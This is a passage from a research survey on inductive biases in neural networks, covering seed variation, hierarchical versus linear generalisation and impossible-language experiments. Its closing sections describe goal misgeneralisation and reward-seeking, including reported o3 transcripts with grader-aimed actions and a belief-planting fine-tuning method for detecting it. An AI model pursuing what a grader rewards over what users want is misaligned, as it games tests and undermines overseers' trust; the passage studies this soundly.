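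Runs with the same score can also differ in how they compute their answers. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), one network matched distant brackets about as accurately as the others but relied on attention in a different layer. A claim about an architecture's internal computation therefore needs evidence from several seeds, even when their scores match.

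### Runs that settle and runs that do not

Qin and colleagues call a statement centre-embedded when a relative clause modifies its subject, because that clause interrupts the main one. In right-branching statements, such as "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the modifier comes at the end. Training on a larger share of centre-embedded statements moves networks towards the hierarchical rule.

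Small changes at either end of the range had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made networks significantly less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. At the other end, networks trained with only 1% centre-embedded statements scored 0%, meaning they followed the linear rule every time. Removing that last 1% raised scores to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries. Networks trained without any centre-embedded statements had no consistent rule for the test sentences. The few centre-embedded statements had apparently made such sentences familiar enough for networks to apply the linear rule to them.

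The researchers also tracked each run over time. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights, every 2,000 training steps, and calculated

total variation = average of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

on the disambiguating questions. A run that stays at 100% has a total variation of 0. One that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 60 percentage points, and its final score depends on when training happens to stop.

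In five mixtures of copied statements, with 50 seeds for each, all the stable runs ended at 100% or 0%. The mixture affected how likely a run was to settle and which rule it settled on. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable runs followed the hierarchical rule and others the linear one. More even mixtures produced more runs that never settled. Training loss and accuracy on ordinary test questions were steady in every run, so the usual checks would not have revealed the swings.

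A training run can be stable even though the network has not learned a rule. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five structures, runs were stable, but the networks did not apply either rule consistently. Networks trained on a single structure chose the main auxiliary in test sentences that resembled that structure and chose at random in the rest. With 5 to 20 structures, many runs were unstable, and with 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. A steady score between 0% and 100% may therefore come from memorised structures. Researchers can detect this by scoring each structure separately.

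Ahuja and colleagues found a possible reason for the swings by switching off some of a network's attention heads (the parts that look up earlier words) without changing its weights. One network scored 30% on disambiguating questions after 15,000 training steps. With one selection of heads it scored 100%, and with another it scored 0% while still answering the ambiguous questions correctly. The researchers could find both selections through most of training, even after the whole network began following the hierarchical rule more often.

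The search used 100 disambiguating examples to choose the heads, so it might have created the rules. But it failed on networks with random weights. It also failed to find a selection of heads that followed the linear rule in networks trained with 10,000 added examples of the hierarchical rule, which suggests that ambiguous data allow both rules to survive in one network. This explanation is incomplete, because networks with one head per layer contained neither a linear nor a hierarchical selection and still scored about 70%, compared with 60% for networks with four heads per layer.

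### When to measure

Training for longer can reverse the result. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for 300,000 steps on the question and tense tasks, with ten seeds for each depth. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences levelled off early. At that point, the average score for the hierarchical rule was below 40% on questions and below 50% on tense. By the end of training, it had risen to nearly 90% on questions and nearly 80% on tense.

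The researchers call this structural grokking, from "grokking", the term for a network generalising long after it has fitted its training data. Qin and colleagues saw the early stage clearly in their runs on the original question data. Every run fell to 0% around the time the training loss levelled off, so a researcher who stopped training at that point would have reported a strong linear bias.

Earlier studies of transformers stopped training early, when accuracy on ordinary examples was highest. This is a standard way to avoid overfitting, but it is a poor guide here because both rules give perfect accuracy on those examples. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score on disambiguating examples would be no better, since it would select for the hierarchical rule. The researcher has to fix the length of training in advance and report results from during training as well as at the end.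 A finding such as "linear after 10,000 steps and hierarchical after 300,000" describes the learner better than either result alone.

Murty and colleagues also tested networks with 2 to 10 layers and counted the seeds whose score ever rose above 80%. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks succeeded rarely or never. This count does not penalize unstable runs, because a network that passed 80% once and then fell back still counts as a success.

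The size of the weights and the sparsity of attention both grew during training at every depth, so neither predicted which depth would generalise best. A measure of how closely a network's computation resembled a tree was highest at the depth that did. Yet even the networks that failed the test had internal trees close to the correct parses, so finding a plausible tree inside a network does not show that it will follow the hierarchical rule.

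Differences between seeds also change during training in models trained on natural text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The models became more alike early in training, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again, although the smaller ones never completed this last phase. Their predictions agreed sooner and more reliably on common words than on rare ones. A small and a large model compared at the same training step may therefore be in different phases, and a test built from rare words may show more variation between seeds.

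### Which words the network learns to predict

Early stopping and unsuitable depth explain some of the older linear results, but many of those studies also used a different training objective, the quantity that training optimizes. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five grammatical tasks, with five seeds for each. In language modelling, the network learns to predict every word of the statement and of the question that follows it. In sequence-to-sequence training, it reads the statement and learns to predict only the question.

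Language modelling was the only objective that consistently gave high scores for the hierarchical rule on all five tasks. Its average on English questions and tense was roughly 75%, though some seeds reached 100%. The other objectives had the same number of training steps on the paired tasks, so stopping early cannot explain their lower scores.

Sequence-to-sequence training used a network with a separate encoder, so the architecture changed along with the objective. A third objective, prefix language modelling, gives a cleaner comparison because it can use the same kind of network as ordinary language modelling and differ only in leaving the words of the statement out of the loss. On English questions, its best average in a search over network sizes was 60%, against 76% for language modelling. But three of the five seeds in that best setting were perfect, so with only five seeds the size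 of the difference is very uncertain. On German questions and passives, prefix language modelling did about as well as language modelling in some settings.

The training objective also affects how to interpret McCoy and colleagues' results for recurrent networks. GRUs that Ahuja and colleagues trained as language models followed the hierarchical rule on questions, but GRUs trained on a sequence-to-sequence objective did not. The score of 0.01 for a GRU without attention therefore describes a GRU trained on one objective, and GRUs trained on another may have a different bias.

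### When the data favour a hierarchical grammar

Learning to predict whole sentences may favour hierarchy because a hierarchical grammar describes them more compactly. Ahuja and colleagues tested this with the Bayesian method that Perfors and colleagues had applied to speech to children. They used a simple agreement task, in which the network learns present-tense sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims". They then wrote grammars that generate the sequences of word categories in the training data.

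Each grammar gets a score:

log posterior = log prior + log likelihood

The prior favours grammars with fewer symbols and rules. In the main analysis, each additional symbol halves one of the factors in the prior, before counting the penalty for its rules. The likelihood measures how probable the training data are under the grammar. The researchers compared the grammars on a varied training set with 120 sentence types and a simple one with 12. Scores closer to zero are better.

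| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Prior, 12 types | Likelihood, 12 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of every sentence type | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Any category may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

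On the varied data, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one, by 23 points, but its complexity penalty is 252 points larger because it needs separate rules to track the number of the latest noun in each kind of sentence. On the simple data, the grammar that allows any order of categories scores best, because there are too few sentence types for a more exact grammar's better fit to outweigh its added complexity.

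Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from each set behaved much as expected from these totals. With 120 types they scored close to 100% for the hierarchical rule. With 12 types they scored about 50%, and changing the number of layers did not produce a preference for hierarchy. The high score could have come from a third rule, "agree with the first noun", so the researchers also checked every verb in each sentence. That rule gets all the verbs right in only 33% of sentences, and the transformers did substantially better.

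The hierarchical and linear grammars kept the same ranking on the varied data under 49 versions of the prior. The link to the networks is weaker, because it rests on two training sets that differ in more than variety. Only the larger set contains relative clauses, including some that modify the subject, and Qin and colleagues found that these push networks towards the hierarchical rule. A training set with many sentence types but no such clauses would help to separate the effect of variety from the effect of the clauses.

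Qin and colleagues object that the Bayesian account does not explain why the hierarchical rule appears late or why results differ across seeds. The totals in the table depend only on the grammars and the data, so they are the same for every seed and at every training step. At most, they indicate which rule an ideal learner would choose, and a network may learn that rule late or never.

### Changing one factor at a time

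To attribute a preference to one cause, a researcher has to change that cause and keep everything else the same. Kuribayashi and Baldwin did this to test whether pictures help a captioning model learn agreement. For the comparison without pictures, they kept the image encoder and replaced each picture with white noise, so both models had the same architecture and captions. Photographs made no substantial difference, but simple drawings of coloured shapes, which matched their captions exactly, led models to the hierarchical rule sooner. Each result averages only two seeds, but the finding for photographs held across many kinds of image encoder.

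Yang and colleagues tried to add a bias to a learner deliberately. They trained small transformers on PoSH-Bench's 10-million-word corpus without direct evidence, for ten passes through the text and with three seeds for each condition. They made three changes to the ordinary model:

- Formal-language pretraining: the model first spends 2,000 steps learning strings of matched brackets, which may prepare it for nested phrases.
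- Tree-guided attention: training encourages the model to pay more attention to words that are close in the sentence's parse.
- A fading preference for recent words: the model starts with a strong tendency to attend to nearby words, which weakens as training continues, in imitation of a child's growing working memory.

The last of these subtracts a penalty from the attention score of each earlier word:

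penalty = 0.6<sup>t</sup> × distance in tokens

where t is the number of the current pass through the text. For a word ten tokens back, the penalty is 6 when t = 1, which divides the word's weight by about 400 relative to the current word. When t = 10, the penalty is 0.06 and reduces the weight by only 6%.

Tree-guided attention gave the best results on three broad tests of grammar, including BLiMP, and the preference for recent words came second. On PoSH-Bench the differences were smaller and less consistent. Tree-guided attention helped with questions and binding but not islands. Islands improved most when the researchers combined bracket pretraining with the preference for recent words. A change that improves a model's grammar in general may therefore make it little better at the constructions used in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

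The experiment does not fully isolate the three biases. The models with tree-guided attention trained on single sentences, while those with the other two changes trained on longer chunks of text. Tree-guided attention also depends on a parser, which adds grammatical information that the corpus does not provide, much as McCoy and colleagues' tree-based networks received correct parses. Bracket pretraining adds training steps as well as nested structure. A control model trained for 2,000 steps on strings without matched brackets would help separate those two effects.

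Three seeds also limit how small a benefit the experiment can detect. In PoSH-Bench's main experiment, transformers of the same size trained on the same corpus had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points on questions. If both conditions vary by that much, two averages of three seeds have to differ by about 8 points to pass a standard significance test. Yang and colleagues add that they used one set of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, and that other settings or other versions of the same bias might work better.

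Changing one factor at a time can also miss combinations that matter. Very deep networks did poorly in Murty and colleagues' language-modelling experiments, but prefix language modelling worked best on English questions with 12 layers in Ahuja and colleagues' search. The effect of depth may therefore depend on the objective. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) instead tests every combination of three properties of the training data, with five, six and four levels, and trains 14 models with different random seeds on each of the 120 resulting datasets. These 1,680 runs are practical only because each model has about a million parameters.

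With pretrained models, researchers can at least measure the randomness of fine-tuning before looking for other causes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those found in people. The researchers fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds. Individual scores varied moderately, but the averages across seeds correlated strongly with the original models' scores. The researchers then compared the effects of instruction data and pretraining. Repeating the fine-tuning does not show how much the scores would change with another pretraining seed.

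### What to report

A claim about the bias of an architecture or training method should come with enough detail for a reader to judge how stable it is:

- The number of seeds, and what they vary. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs, a researcher needs 29 runs. For an outcome that occurs in 31% of runs, eight are enough. With fewer runs, the claim should be about those networks and not about the design.
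- The score of every run, preferably as a plot with one dot per seed. The mean can go beside it, along with the number of runs above 95%, below 5% and in between. Failed runs belong in the plot too, with their scores on the ordinary test.
- The scores at regular checkpoints, on both ambiguous and disambiguating items, and the rule for stopping. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention develops in a small language model, repeated its analysis for nine seeds at all 154 published checkpoints.
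- The hyperparameters, including depth, learning rate and training objective, and how the researcher chose them. Each design in a comparison should get an equally thorough search. A claim that a design cannot learn a rule needs an especially wide one, such as Ahuja and colleagues' search over depths from 2 to 16 layers, numbers of attention heads and sizes of word representation.
- The exact mixture of training examples, including any copied sentences, since a change of 1% can alter the result.
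- The variation between repeated runs of the same design, set against the difference between designs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which does not show how much a model changes when someone trains it again.

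## Comparing how easily different rules are learned

The tests described so far leave out the training data that would show which rule is right. Another design includes it, with one training set that follows rule A throughout and another that follows rule B. The researcher trains separate models on each set and compares how quickly they learn or how much error remains at the end.

This is consistent with the principle that bias shows only when the training data leave at least two rules open, because even data that eventually single out one rule leave several open at first. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of rule A, and each example favours the rule that produced it by 3 to 1. If a rule counts as learned once the odds for it reach 27 to 1, the learner needs one example to learn rule A from data produced by A. It needs five to learn rule B from data produced by B, because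 the odds for B start at 1 to 9. After 20 examples, the learner is practically certain of the right rule in both cases, and the difference has disappeared.

Final accuracy can hide a strong bias, as it did when McCoy and colleagues trained tree-based and sequential networks on unambiguous questions. Comparing learning speed requires evaluating the models throughout training.

The two rules must also require the same amount of learning. Tosolini and Blevins (2025), in *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages*, trained GPT-2 on artificial languages with between 1 and 64 classes of verb, each class with its own endings. Models trained from scratch on the language with one class chose the right ending 76.2% of the time after 100 sentences, while those trained on the language with 64 classes needed about 10,000 sentences to do as well. After a million sentences,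 all the models scored at least 97.5% on verbs from the training data. But a language with 64 classes has 64 times as many endings to memorise, so even an unbiased learner would need more data for it.

### Description length as a measure of bias

Lovering and colleagues used description length to measure how easily a model extracts a feature. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, used it to compare whole rules, in a way that combines an ambiguous training set with a test of learning speed:

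1. Train the learner on ambiguous examples.
2. Show it a new input and record the probability p that it gives to rule A's answer.
3. Add that answer to the training set, retrain, and go on to the next input.
4. Add up −log p over all the new inputs.
5. Start again from the ambiguous examples and do the same with rule B's answers.

The learner is biased towards the rule with the smaller total. Suppose its only training example is that 3 becomes 6, which fits the rules "double it", "add 3" and "always answer 6". For the input 4, the learner gives a probability of 1/2 to 6, 1/4 to 8 and 1/8 to 7, so the doubling answer takes 2 bits and the adding answer takes 3. After retraining on the doubling answer, the learner gives 10 a probability of 1/2 for the input 5, which adds 1 bit. After retraining on the adding answer instead, it gives 8 a probability of 1/8, which adds 3 bits. The totals are 3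 bits for doubling and 6 for adding. An ordinary test would show only that the learner answers 6 for the input 4, not that it favours doubling over adding.

In one of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks, the learner sees four strings of nine letters, such as "aaaabaaaa", and must output the middle letter, which is also the fifth. The hierarchical rule is "output the middle letter" and the linear rule is "output the fifth letter". The new strings have 5 to 13 letters. The table gives the share of 100 seeds that followed each rule perfectly, and the description lengths in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

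| Network | Seeds, middle | Seeds, fifth | Length, middle | Length, fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% | 31.04 | 61.84 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.32 | 57.20 |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 100% | 202.64 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.84 | 35.04 |

Counting perfect seeds gives almost no information about the LSTM without attention, since 95 of its 100 seeds followed neither rule. However, its description lengths show a clear preference for the middle letter.

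It is doubtful that this preference is hierarchical, because a learner that outputs the rarer letter, or the only letter if there is just one, gives the same answer as the hierarchical rule on every string in the test. The result also depends on dropout, which means randomly switching off units during training. Kharitonov and Chaabouni used a dropout rate of 0.5 and found that lower rates pushed learners towards the linear rule. They think this explains why McCoy and colleagues, who used a rate of 0.1, found that LSTMs generalised linearly.

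### Altered versions of English

The best-known comparison of learning speed came out of a dispute over whether language models can tell us anything about human language. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that such models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", meaning that they would learn a language no child could acquire as readily as a real one. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of the BabyLM corpus, with five seeds for each version. There were three families:

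- **Shuffled:** the words of each sentence are in a random order, or in an order fixed by the length of the sentence, or rearranged only within small windows.
- **Reversed:** all or part of each sentence runs backwards.
- **Counting:** verbs lose their endings, and a marker for singular or plural appears four words or four tokens later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

Each family has a control that stays close to English. In the control for the counting languages, the marker comes right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

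Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by the shuffles fixed by sentence length and then local shuffles, which were easier to learn when the window was smaller. Unaltered English was easier than any of the shuffled versions throughout training. Reversed English was much closer in perplexity to its control, and the counting languages differed very little from theirs.

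Kallini and colleagues also measured how well models predicted the marker itself, because it is only one token among many. Models predicted it best when it followed the verb, less well when it came four tokens later, and worst when it came four words later, though they still learned the counting rules fairly well. The researchers then swapped internal activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects. They found that all the models tracked agreement in much the same way, but the control models learned to do so sooner.

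Kallini and colleagues concluded that impossible languages are harder for GPT-2 to learn. They suggested that this is because GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together.

### Hunter's objection

Linguists regard counting rules as impossible because human languages have many rules that link distant words through phrase structure, but none that link them by counting. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the counting languages do not test this contrast. In the control language, the marker is next to the verb, so the experiment compares a rule that counts across a distance with a rule that involves no distance. Both languages keep the hierarchical rules of English for agreement and questions, and the counting language adds one more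 rule.

A bigram model can represent neither counting nor phrases, so it cannot prefer one to the other. It would still do better on the control than on the counting language, because the marker always follows a verb in the control but may follow "bookshelf", "it" or "a" in the counting language.

Hunter proposes two fairer comparisons. One keeps the counting language and sets it against a language that puts the marker at the end of the verb's object:

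- Counting: "He clean the bookshelf with glee S"
- Phrase structure: "He clean the bookshelf S with glee"

The other comparison keeps the control and changes the rule it is compared with, so that the marker comes four words after the place where an auxiliary such as "will" would stand. Hunter admits that this comparison is still flawed, because the marker in the control always follows a verb and is easier to predict.

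In the version with the object, the phrase "He clean the bookshelf" may be followed by the marker or by more of the object, such as "that is messy", so a model cannot predict the marker's position with certainty, whereas the counting rule fixes it. If researchers scored only the marker, this difference could look like a preference for counting, so they also need to score the words after it.

Hunter's objection does not affect the results on shuffling. It also does not apply to the difference between counting tokens and counting words, since the marker is separated from the verb in both languages. But that difference concerns the unit a model counts in, not whether it prefers phrase structure to counting. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) notes that the main question remains open.

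### Nine languages instead of one

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the comparison in nine languages, including Danish and Hebrew, with six altered versions of each. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. The real language had the lower average perplexity during training in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Most of the paired learning curves were nearly identical.

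The total combines very different results for different alterations. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in eight of nine cases when the altered version swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when it was fully reversed, and two of nine when it swapped the first and third words of each sentence. These counts also ignore the size of each difference. The result is good evidence against a general preference for real languages, but it does not show that GPT-2 has no bias about word order.

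Ziv and colleagues list differences in method that might explain why their results conflict with those of Kallini and colleagues, including hyperparameters, the amount of text and tokenization. They argue that a sound measure should give similar results despite such changes. That is fair, but their own results may be less stable than they look. They report about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour per experiment, which is enough for only one run on each of their 81 datasets.

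They also found that real languages as a group are not easier than altered ones. Every version of Russian and Italian, real or altered, was harder than every version of the other seven languages. This is weak evidence about bias towards a rule, because languages also differ in vocabulary and many other things that affect perplexity.

### Difficulty without a bias about the rule

A sentence of five different words can appear in 120 orders. If a program picks one at random, the choice adds log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits of information, about 1.4 bits per word. No learner can predict those bits, whatever its biases. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a commentary on the debate, argues more generally that the impossible languages that are hard for models to learn are simply more complex or more random.

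Results from larger models agree with this for random shuffling. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models of several sizes on Kallini and colleagues' languages. The table gives perplexity on each control, then on the altered version.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 23.24, 42.73 | 2.47, 3.44 |
| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | 23.24, 36.79 | 2.47, 2.89 |
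| Every other token first, then the rest | 23.24, 30.28 | 2.47, 2.72 |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 21.00, 23.08 | 2.33, 2.40 |
| Marker four words after the verb | 24.26, 32.14 | 2.47, 2.50 |

The gap for the counting language shrank from about a third to 1.2%, but the gap for random shuffling did not close with model size. Among the Qwen models, it grew from 33.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 39.3% at 14 billion, as expected if part of the gap comes from randomness that is impossible for any model to predict.

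Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on altered text and concluded that large models rely on meaning more than on grammar and can master impossible languages. But the models had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text, so they may only have needed to learn how to convert the altered text back into English. The results therefore do not show how a model of that size would learn a counting language from scratch.

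Shuffles fixed by sentence length add almost no information. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, used this to hold overall predictability nearly constant. For each sentence length up to 80 words, they drew one new order and applied it to every sentence of that length. Writing down all 80 orders would take less than 2 kilobytes, against a training set of 650,000 sentences. They drew the orders with

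P(order) ∝ e<sup>−θd</sup>

where d is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original. A large positive θ keeps the original order, θ = 0 makes every order equally likely, and a large negative θ reverses the sentence.

In all ten European languages tested, small transformers trained from scratch did worst around θ = 0, where word order is most irregular. Full reversal made hardly any difference. Extra randomness cannot explain this pattern, so it reveals something about the learner. It fits a bias towards locality, since reversal keeps neighbouring words together while irregular orders separate them. But the irregular orders are also harder for another reason. The order depends on sentence length, so a model that reads from left to right cannot determine at the start which of the 80 orders applies.

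A locality bias is a real inductive bias, but it would make a counting rule and a phrase-structure rule equally hard to learn if both moved the marker equally far from the verb. The experiment whose control rule puts the marker next to the verb cannot distinguish a locality bias from a bias against counting.

Results also depend on whether researchers shuffle whole words or pieces of words. Mayer Martins and colleagues moved whole words. When they instead shuffled the pieces into which a tokenizer splits words, models did worse, especially in languages such as Finnish that have more pieces per word. Kallini and colleagues had shuffled pieces, which may have exaggerated the effect of word order. Differences in difficulty between the ten languages depended mainly on vocabulary. A statistical model using figures such as sentence length and the share of the text made up of the 100 most common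 words explained 97% of the variation in difficulty for languages it had not been fitted to. Whether linguists class a language's word order as free or fixed made no significant difference to how much irregular order hurt performance.

### Unusual but possible word orders

Some combinations of word order are rare but possible. Languages that put the verb before its object, like English, usually have prepositions, while those that put it after, like Japanese, usually have postpositions. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) broke five such patterns, one at a time, in both English and Japanese. They trained two kinds of transformer on 100 million words of each version, with three random seeds. Using both languages helps distinguish a preference for consistent word order from a preference for one direction.

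At the end of training, only one of the ten altered languages had significantly higher perplexity than the original. On minimal pairs that tested the altered word order directly, models trained on the real languages did better over the course of training in all ten cases. The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears, because each test treated 12 checkpoints from each of six runs as 72 separate results, and checkpoints from the same run are far from independent.

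The altered corpora also contained mistakes. In the version of English with verb and object swapped, about a quarter of the program's swaps were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the swaps it should have made. An inconsistent language is harder to predict than a consistent one, even for a learner with no preference between the two orders. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these mistakes could explain some or all of their results, though the similar final perplexities are evidence against this.

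Generating text from an artificial grammar avoids parsing mistakes. In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) generated 192 languages from one grammar by combining all six orders of subject, verb and object with five two-way choices, such as preposition or postposition. The languages had the same sentence structures with the same probabilities and differed only in word order. Arzt and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on ten separate datasets for each language.

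The models did better when modifiers came before the words they modify. The effect was largest for relative clauses, where putting the clause before the noun lowered perplexity by 4 to 7 points, although about four times as many human languages put it after. The easiest order of subject, verb and object depended on the amount of training data. With 5 megabytes of text, subject-object-verb languages were the easiest on average. With 10 megabytes, the three orders with the verb before the subject were easier than the other three, and the English order, subject-verb-object, was the hardest.

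The results differed again on real languages. Models trained on 5 megabytes showed no clear preference among basic word orders, but with 1,000 megabytes, languages with the English order were the easiest and those with the Japanese order the hardest. Arzt and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the available text. They also suggest that the preference in the artificial languages may come partly from how a grammar without meaning spreads uncertainty over a sentence, rather than from the architecture. Some words can be easier to predict than others even when overall probabilities are equal.

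### The same question with an ambiguous training set

*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) studies word order without comparing languages. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" and not "fluffy two dogs". Across languages, adjectives tend to stand closest to the noun, then numbers, then words like "these". The researchers took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and rewrote every noun phrase that combined these kinds of modifier, so that each noun had at most one kind. The text still contained phrases like "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs", but none that showed the order of "two" and "fluffy".

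The experiment used models with 52, 110 and 350 million parameters, trained with five seeds for each size and tested on 150 pairs of phrases. The models chose the human-like order 76.0%, 73.3% and 70.0% of the time, respectively. Each comparison is between two orders of the same words within one model, so a difference in difficulty between two languages cannot explain the preference.

The models' preference might still come from a surface cue, because adjectives are more closely associated with particular nouns than numbers are, and a model could put the more closely associated word next to the noun. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld measured these associations in the training text and found that they predicted the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. Indirect evidence is harder to rule out. The filter ignored articles, so phrases like "the two dogs" stayed in the corpus and may have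 taught models that words like "these" come first. That would help to explain a score of up to 94% on phrases like "these two dogs". The same evidence should have helped equally with phrases like "these fluffy dogs", but the models' preference was weakest there, whereas people in similar experiments tend to show their strongest preference on that combination.

### Choosing a design

An ambiguous training set works better when the researcher wants to know which rule a learner adopts without decisive evidence, and the two rules agree on enough ordinary sentences to train a model. The researcher then compares two answers from one model, so most differences between languages do not affect the comparison.

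When two rules almost never agree, the only option is to train a separate model on each and compare how quickly they learn. Normal and reversed English, for example, share almost no sentences, so there is almost no ambiguous data to train on. Learning speed is also informative when every model learns the same rule from ambiguous data and the researcher wants to know how strong that preference is, which inoculation can also measure. It is also useful for finding out how much text a model needs to learn an unfavoured pattern.

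A researcher who compares separate models should match the languages for total information, sentence length, tokens per word and the distance between dependent words, and should train n-gram models on both. If the same language is harder for an n-gram model by a similar margin, local word statistics may account for the whole difference. The comparison should cover the full learning curve, both on the whole text and on items that involve the altered rule. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics by two of Kallini's co-authors, points to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. A model's success on an impossible language therefore does not by itself show that its biases differ from ours. The reply recommends studying which altered languages are hard for a model instead of whether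 it can learn them at all.

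## Testing what goals and traits fine-tuning teaches

Training data can also leave open what goal a model should pursue. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game, and in training the coin is always at the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" then earn the same reward in every training level. The two goals lead to different behavior only in a level where the coin is somewhere else.

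Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 on such an agent, which had learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray rather than signs of the disease.

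An agent may follow the wrong rule for a while even when the training data include cases where that rule fails. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent had to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left, then to head for the top-left region while passing through the cheese if possible, and later to go straight to the cheese. As with the grammar tasks, a researcher who stopped training early would have reported a different rule.

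Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used over 100 training pipelines to train agents on one or more tasks in sequence, then tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They point to salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour, which fits the earlier finding that text classifiers tend to use whichever feature is easier to extract.

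### Pleasing the user or the grader

Language models also learn by reinforcement, often from an automatic grader such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. Two rules then compete: "do what the user or developer wants" and "do what the grader rewards". Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. ("Belief" here means information that the model acts on as if it were true.)

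No training example can reward the rule "do what the user wants" over the rule "do what the grader rewards", because the grader assigns the reward. More examples therefore cannot correct a reward-seeker in the way that red triangles correct a learner who thinks "blick" means "blue thing". If the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, both rules earn full reward and the example is ambiguous. If the grader makes a mistake, such as accepting a program that edits its own tests, the example separates the rules but rewards the wrong one, and fixing the grader makes the example ambiguous again.

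A model's written reasoning gives some evidence about which rule it follows, but not enough to establish it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues therefore looked for a behavioural test that doesn't depend on the model explaining itself.

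### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

Their method changes what the model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour follows. It uses neutral choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. The steps are:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
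2. Write a matching set in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compare how often they use comprehensions.

A model that follows the grader will use more comprehensions after the first set of documents, and one that follows users will use more after the second. The documents describe what the grader and users favour but not how AI models behave, so that the model can't imitate a behaviour it has read about.

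The score is

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = log[R / (1 − R)]

R₁ is the share of programs that use comprehensions when the copy writing them has learned that the grader rewards comprehensions, and R₂ is the same share for the other copy. A positive gap means that the model tends to write what the grader rewards. Log odds allow comparison between common and rare habits. A rise from 1% to 5% counts about as much as one from 50% to 84%, because both multiply the odds by roughly five.

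Højmark and colleagues first tried teaching one party's preference at a time, but this failed. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to please users may adopt the grader's preference because it infers that users share it. Giving users and the grader conflicting preferences rules out this explanation.

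### Checking the test on models with known goals

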